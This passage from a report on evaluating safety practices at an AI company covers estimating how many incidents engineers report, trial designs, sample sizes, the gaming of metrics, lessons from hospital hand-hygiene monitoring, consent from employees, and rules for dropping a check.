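| Reports of real events | 4 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Events the search found | 20 | 12 | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, already reported | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Estimated share reported | 10% | 83% | 10% | 10% |
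| Estimated total events | 40 | 24 | 200 | 40 |

With better reporting, the company has fewer events than before and knows about most of them. In the next column, engineers are no more willing to report than before, and there are five times as many events. In the last column, they have sent 16 reports that don't describe real events, perhaps because a manager set a target.

The estimates are rough. Two matches out of 20 are so few that the true share could easily be 3% or 30%. The method also assumes that the search and the engineers find events independently. In practice, both will find the obvious events, which makes the share look too high and the total too low. The company should treat 83% as a sign of improvement but should not rely on the exact figure.

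Other figures can support or contradict the hopeful reading. The number of agent runs matters, because 200 events in 500,000 runs is the same rate as 40 in 100,000. If the hopeful reading is right, serious events that would come to light without a report, for instance through an outsider's complaint, should not increase. The time between an event and its report should get shorter, and more of the reports should lead to a change in a tool or rule. If engineers keep reporting the same event, the company is failing to fix the problem.

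A fall in the number of reports needs the same care. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* covers a year in which American charter operators' staff sent 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, fewer than the year before. The foundation took the decline as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but it also plans to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". If the AI company's reports drop from 20 to eight, it can repeat its search for events and see what share of them engineers reported. If that share has fallen from ten in every 12 to three, the drop is probably due to engineers reporting less, and someone should check when they last got a reply.

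## Testing whether the change worked and lasts

When the number of reports rises from four to 20, a new search of the transcripts can show whether engineers now report a larger share of incidents, but not why. They may like the new form, or they may have read about a break-in at another company that month. To separate the two explanations, the company has to estimate how many reports its engineers would have sent without the form.

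### Three ways to compare

Suppose a company with 20 teams starts showing failed tests on the page where engineers follow their training runs. It wants to know whether more failures now get a proper diagnosis. It could find out in three ways:

- Before-and-after comparison: every team gets the new page on 1 March, and the company compares April with February.
- Cluster trial: a lottery picks ten teams to get the page in March, and the other ten keep the old one until June.
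- Staggered rollout, which researchers call a stepped wedge trial: a lottery decides the order, and four more teams get the page each month from March to July.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Lasting differences between teams, since each team is compared with itself | Anything else that changed that spring, or recovery from a bad spell |
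| Cluster trial | Company-wide changes, which affect both groups | Chance differences between a few teams, and practices that spread to the comparison teams |
| Staggered rollout | Lasting differences between teams, and company-wide changes if the analysis handles them correctly | A wrong assumption about those changes, or an effect that builds up slowly |

The before-and-after comparison can mislead badly. In the antibiotic trial, even the control group improved by 11 percentage points.

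In a staggered rollout, more teams have the new page in June than in March, so any general improvement over the spring looks like an effect of the page. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, distinguish two comparisons in such a trial. One compares teams that have the page with teams still waiting for it in the same month, and the lottery makes this comparison fair. The other compares each team with its own past and has the same weakness as any before-and-after study. Most analyses combine the two, so the same-month comparison is worth reporting separately. Most AI companies have a small number of dissimilar teams. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, argue that a staggered rollout carries a greater risk of bias than an ordinary cluster trial, especially under those conditions.

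Researchers disagree about when a staggered rollout is justified. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommend it for interventions that will probably do more good than harm, because everyone eventually gets them. Hargreaves and colleagues reply that if nobody doubts the benefit, there is no ethical reason to make some groups wait just to measure it. They accept the design when an organisation has to introduce something in stages anyway. A company with only one engineer to install the new page could easily draw lots to decide the order in which groups get it. If the company could give everyone the page at once but doesn't know whether the page helps, a cluster trial is the safer choice.

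### How many observations a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real effect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two percentages. With those two choices it becomes:

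observations per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the change and p₂ the rate with it. If engineers diagnose 50% of failures now and the company hopes for 75%, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Dividing by 0.25², or 0.0625, gives 7, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 55, the number of failures needed in each group.

This assumes that every observation is independent, but failures from one team resemble each other. The within-team correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 (none) to 1 (every failure in a team gets the same treatment). To allow for it, the company multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation, where m is observations per team. With 25 observations per team and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2.

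| Rise from 50% | Comparable effect | Observations per group, if independent | Teams per group, with 25 observations each | Fewest teams per group, with unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pp | Removing a major obstacle | 55 | 5 | 3 |
| 6.2 pp | The average gain from audit and feedback | About 1,000 | 90 | 51 |
| 1.4 pp | The average government nudge | About 20,000 | 1,800 | 1,001 |

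The last column uses a check from *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011). The number of teams per group has to exceed the independent sample multiplied by the correlation. Below that number, a longer test doesn't help, because it only adds data about the same few teams. The paper's example was a plan to raise breastfeeding from 40% to 50% in a region with 40 teams of midwives. Studying 22 women per team would have been enough at a correlation of 0.005, but no number of women would have been enough at 0.07.

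A correlation of 0.05 may be too low for staff behaviour. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* notes that correlations tend to be larger for what staff do than for what happens to patients. In a large set of measures of maternity care, a quarter of the correlations were above 0.33. At 0.2, the multiplier would be 5.8, and detecting even the 25-point effect would require 13 teams per group. The company can estimate its own correlation from old logs before starting.

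Having very few teams creates a further problem, because standard statistical methods assume many. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated trials of a treatment that had no effect, with six clusters in total. Without a correction, common methods gave a significant result in about 8% to 18% of the trials instead of 5%. A simple remedy is to calculate one percentage for each team and compare the percentages using a t-test, which allows for small numbers of teams. This raises the number of teams needed per group from the five in the table to about six.

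With three teams per group, even if all three teams with the new page beat all three without it, that is weak evidence that the page worked. Six teams can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits put the three best-scoring teams in the same group. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this lopsided, in either direction, one time in ten. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, put the minimum at four per group and recommend more.

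### When engineers change teams

Engineers who move between teams take their habits and configuration files with them, which can make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Suppose the page raises the diagnosis rate from 50% to 75%, but newcomers from the other group handle 10% of each group's failures and keep working in their old way. The teams with the page then diagnose 72.5% of failures and the others 52.5%, so the measured effect is 20 points instead of 25.

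When engineers move between teams, they blur the comparison more if the company is testing training, which stays with the person, than if it is testing a team's tool, which newcomers get the day they arrive. Either way, the company should keep engineers who move during the test in the analysis, because they may be unusually overworked or unusually good, and dropping them could bias the result. If most moves happen within a department, the company can assign whole departments instead of teams, but then it has fewer units to compare.

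Sometimes it is better to assign individual engineers than whole teams, even if some of the comparison group gets exposed to the change. According to *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, about one in eight people in the comparison groups of mental-health trials typically received the treatment anyway. If that happened here, the 25-point effect would shrink to about 22, and the company would need 72 observations per group instead of 55, but assigning teams would require 121. Assigning individuals works for a message that only one engineer sees, but not for a shared release tool.

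### What one company can detect

With ten teams in each group and 25 observations per team, the company can reliably detect a rise of about 19 points. This sample is large enough to test whether reserved computing time or an automatic trigger works, but far too small to test a reminder. Measuring each team for a few months beforehand and adjusting for its starting rate makes the test more sensitive, and these figures are often already in the logs.

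Very large companies can detect much smaller effects on events that happen many times a day. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a randomised test at Meta on 82,000 code changes and another on 28,000 authors. An AI company with as many relevant events could detect a 1.4-point effect, the average for government nudges, if it could randomise each event separately. But a company that releases 120 models a year would need more than 300 years to reach 40,000 releases.

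Nine companies with 20 teams each could pool their results to reach the 180 teams needed to detect an average gain from feedback, provided that each company randomly chose which of its own teams received feedback and all nine counted the same action. In Melbourne, 21 general practices have joined a shared programme that sends doctors reports on their own work and tests improvements to the reports. EMPHN's *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026) calls it an "implementation laboratory". The programme has not yet shown whether patients benefit. In the pilot, 83% of the doctors thought the reports would probably improve care, but only 37% gave reading them high or moderate priority.

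A shared register would also record the trials that failed. Of the nudge-unit trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected, 87% had never appeared in a paper. If each AI company publishes only its successes, the others will copy practices that work less well than they seem to.

### Choosing what to measure

A test needs to measure whether engineers follow the practice and whether safety improves, and to check that nobody is producing good figures without doing the work.

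| Practice | Act, from logs | Safety result | Check for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | The full suite finished on the right version before the release request | Share of planted faults that engineers find | An inspector asks a few engineers to explain a transcript |
| Weights | Engineers load weights with the approved tool | Private copies found by a nightly search | A search for large files with misleading names |
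| Reporting | The report arrived on the day of the event | Share of independently discovered events that engineers had reported | Share of reports that describe a real event |

Serious incidents are usually too rare to show whether the change worked. If 2% of releases led to one, a company would need about 2,300 releases per group to detect a fall to 1%, even if the releases were independent. Planted faults are less realistic, but the company can plant as many as it needs.

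The check for gaming matters because a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose engineers who keep a transcript open for ten minutes find 70% of planted faults, while those who close it sooner find 30%. Reading time is then a useful sign of care. If the company starts to reward it, some engineers will leave transcripts open without reading them. Average recorded reading time will rise, but these engineers will find no more faults, and the company will no longer be able to tell from the log who is careful.

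*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Meta of 15,794 code changes that an AI model had rated as the riskiest 5%. Half followed the usual process. The other half got an extra reviewer, and engineers who tried to submit the code without resolving the warning had to give a reason. In that half, the share of changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold was 9.56% higher in relative terms, and engineers abandoned 13% more changes.

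However, an author could clear the warning by lowering the score, so the score was both the target and the measure of success. Authors may have made their code safer, or only lowered its score. Reviewers also wrote 6% more comments, which is consistent with safer code, but the trial didn't count failures after the code went live.

Meta's researchers were more careful about side effects. They tracked how long changes took to process, which rose by only 0.45%. In an earlier test of reminders sent to slow reviewers, the company also measured how long people spent looking at the code, according to DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*. A fall would have suggested that reviewers were approving changes without reading them. An AI company can also measure something that would get worse if engineers were cutting corners, without basing bonuses on it.

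### Hand-washing under electronic monitoring

A change that works in its first quarter may fade by its third year. The most detailed evidence comes from hospitals, where staff often clean their hands less than half as often as they should. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 units at 42 hospitals, where more than 5,200 nurses and other caregivers wore badges that recorded when they used a soap or sanitiser dispenser. The units started at different times over three years, which let the researchers separate the effect of the badges from general trends, although the order was not random.

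UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that daily dispenser use, adjusted for the number of beds, rose from 28.4 to 46 when monitoring began. Use didn't change among staff without monitoring badges. Among monitored staff, it kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above the starting point. A company that stopped measuring after a year and a half would have missed the decline.

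Staats and colleagues found that hand hygiene in the nine units that stopped monitoring individuals fell below its level before the badges arrived. The monitoring may have crowded out some of the staff's own motivation, but Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, said in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that they had no data on the psychology behind the fall. The units that stopped may also have differed from the rest. A new manager with other priorities, for example, could have both ended the monitoring and let standards slip.

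Monitoring helped most in units where staff already washed their hands relatively often, whereas in the feedback trials low performers tended to gain more. Perhaps a badge can support a norm that colleagues already share but can't create one. The technology can also fail. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit that gave its staff electronic bracelets and eventually removed the system.

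An AI company that monitors how engineers handle model weights should therefore plan to keep paying for the monitoring, and measure engineers' behaviour again after one, two and three years. Changes to tools probably need less upkeep. An automatic test will still run in its third year even if nobody remembers why the company introduced it, although engineers may have found ways around it by then.

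### Testing on employees

Engineers in such a test are research subjects who depend on the researcher for their salaries. Hemming and Taljaard warn that assigning whole groups does not remove the need for individual consent, though ethics committees sometimes waive it for studies that use routine records. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse when their employer asks for consent, so a company in the EU usually needs another legal basis for handling their data. In Germany, the company must also involve the works council before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

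Whatever the law requires, the company can tell engineers what it is doing:

> From March to June we are comparing two versions of the training-run page. We assigned the versions to teams by lottery. We count how many failed tests get a diagnosis, and some of the failures are planted. Nobody who decides your pay or promotion will see figures for individuals, and we will delete those figures in September. If you object, or the page causes problems, you can write to Ana, who doesn't report to your manager.

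People who know about a test may try harder. If both groups know, the comparison stays fair, but the rates may be higher than in an ordinary month. The company should also let somebody outside the project stop the test if the new page does harm, for example by hiding an urgent alert.

### Acting without a trial

A comparison group isn't justified when a hazard is serious enough and its remedy obvious enough. Suppose a misconfiguration connects one test run in 100 to the open internet, and an engineer can fix it for every team in two days. If ten comparison teams went without the fix and made 300 runs between them during a three-month trial, the company would expect three of those runs to reach the internet. The trial would only confirm that a disconnected machine can't reach it. The company should instead fix the fault everywhere at once and then check that the connections have stopped.

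The case for acting is weaker when the remedy is expensive or relies on people. Requiring a second approver, for example, could drive engineers to use private copies, even though it seems obviously safer. If the danger is urgent, the company can protect everyone immediately and compare two versions of the protection by assigning them at random, such as a block with a short explanation and one with a link to the approved route.

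### When to drop a practice

Safety steps are easier to add than to remove, because no manager wants to be the one who cancelled a check before an accident. A company can make removal easier by agreeing on a rule before the test, starting with the smallest gain that would justify the time the step takes. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning a study around this same difference.

For example, suppose a company asks a second engineer to spend an hour checking every diagnosis. The company decides that the check is worthwhile only if it raises the share of planted faults found by at least 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval in the table is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

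| Estimated gain (95% confidence interval) | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2 pp (−3 to 7) | Drop the check, since even the top of the range is below 10 |
| 4 pp (−8 to 16) | Extend the test once, to a fixed date, and drop the check if the estimate is still below 10 |
| 14 pp (5 to 23) | Keep the check, and test it again in a year |

The company should decide in advance when to look at the results and keep to that schedule. If a manager looks at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

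This rule doesn't suit every practice. The law may require a step whatever the test result. A safeguard against a rare disaster may have no visible effect for years, so the company should judge it by drills and planted faults rather than by the absence of disasters. When the company drops a practice, it should keep measuring for several months, because the hospital units that switched off their monitoring ended up worse than they had started.
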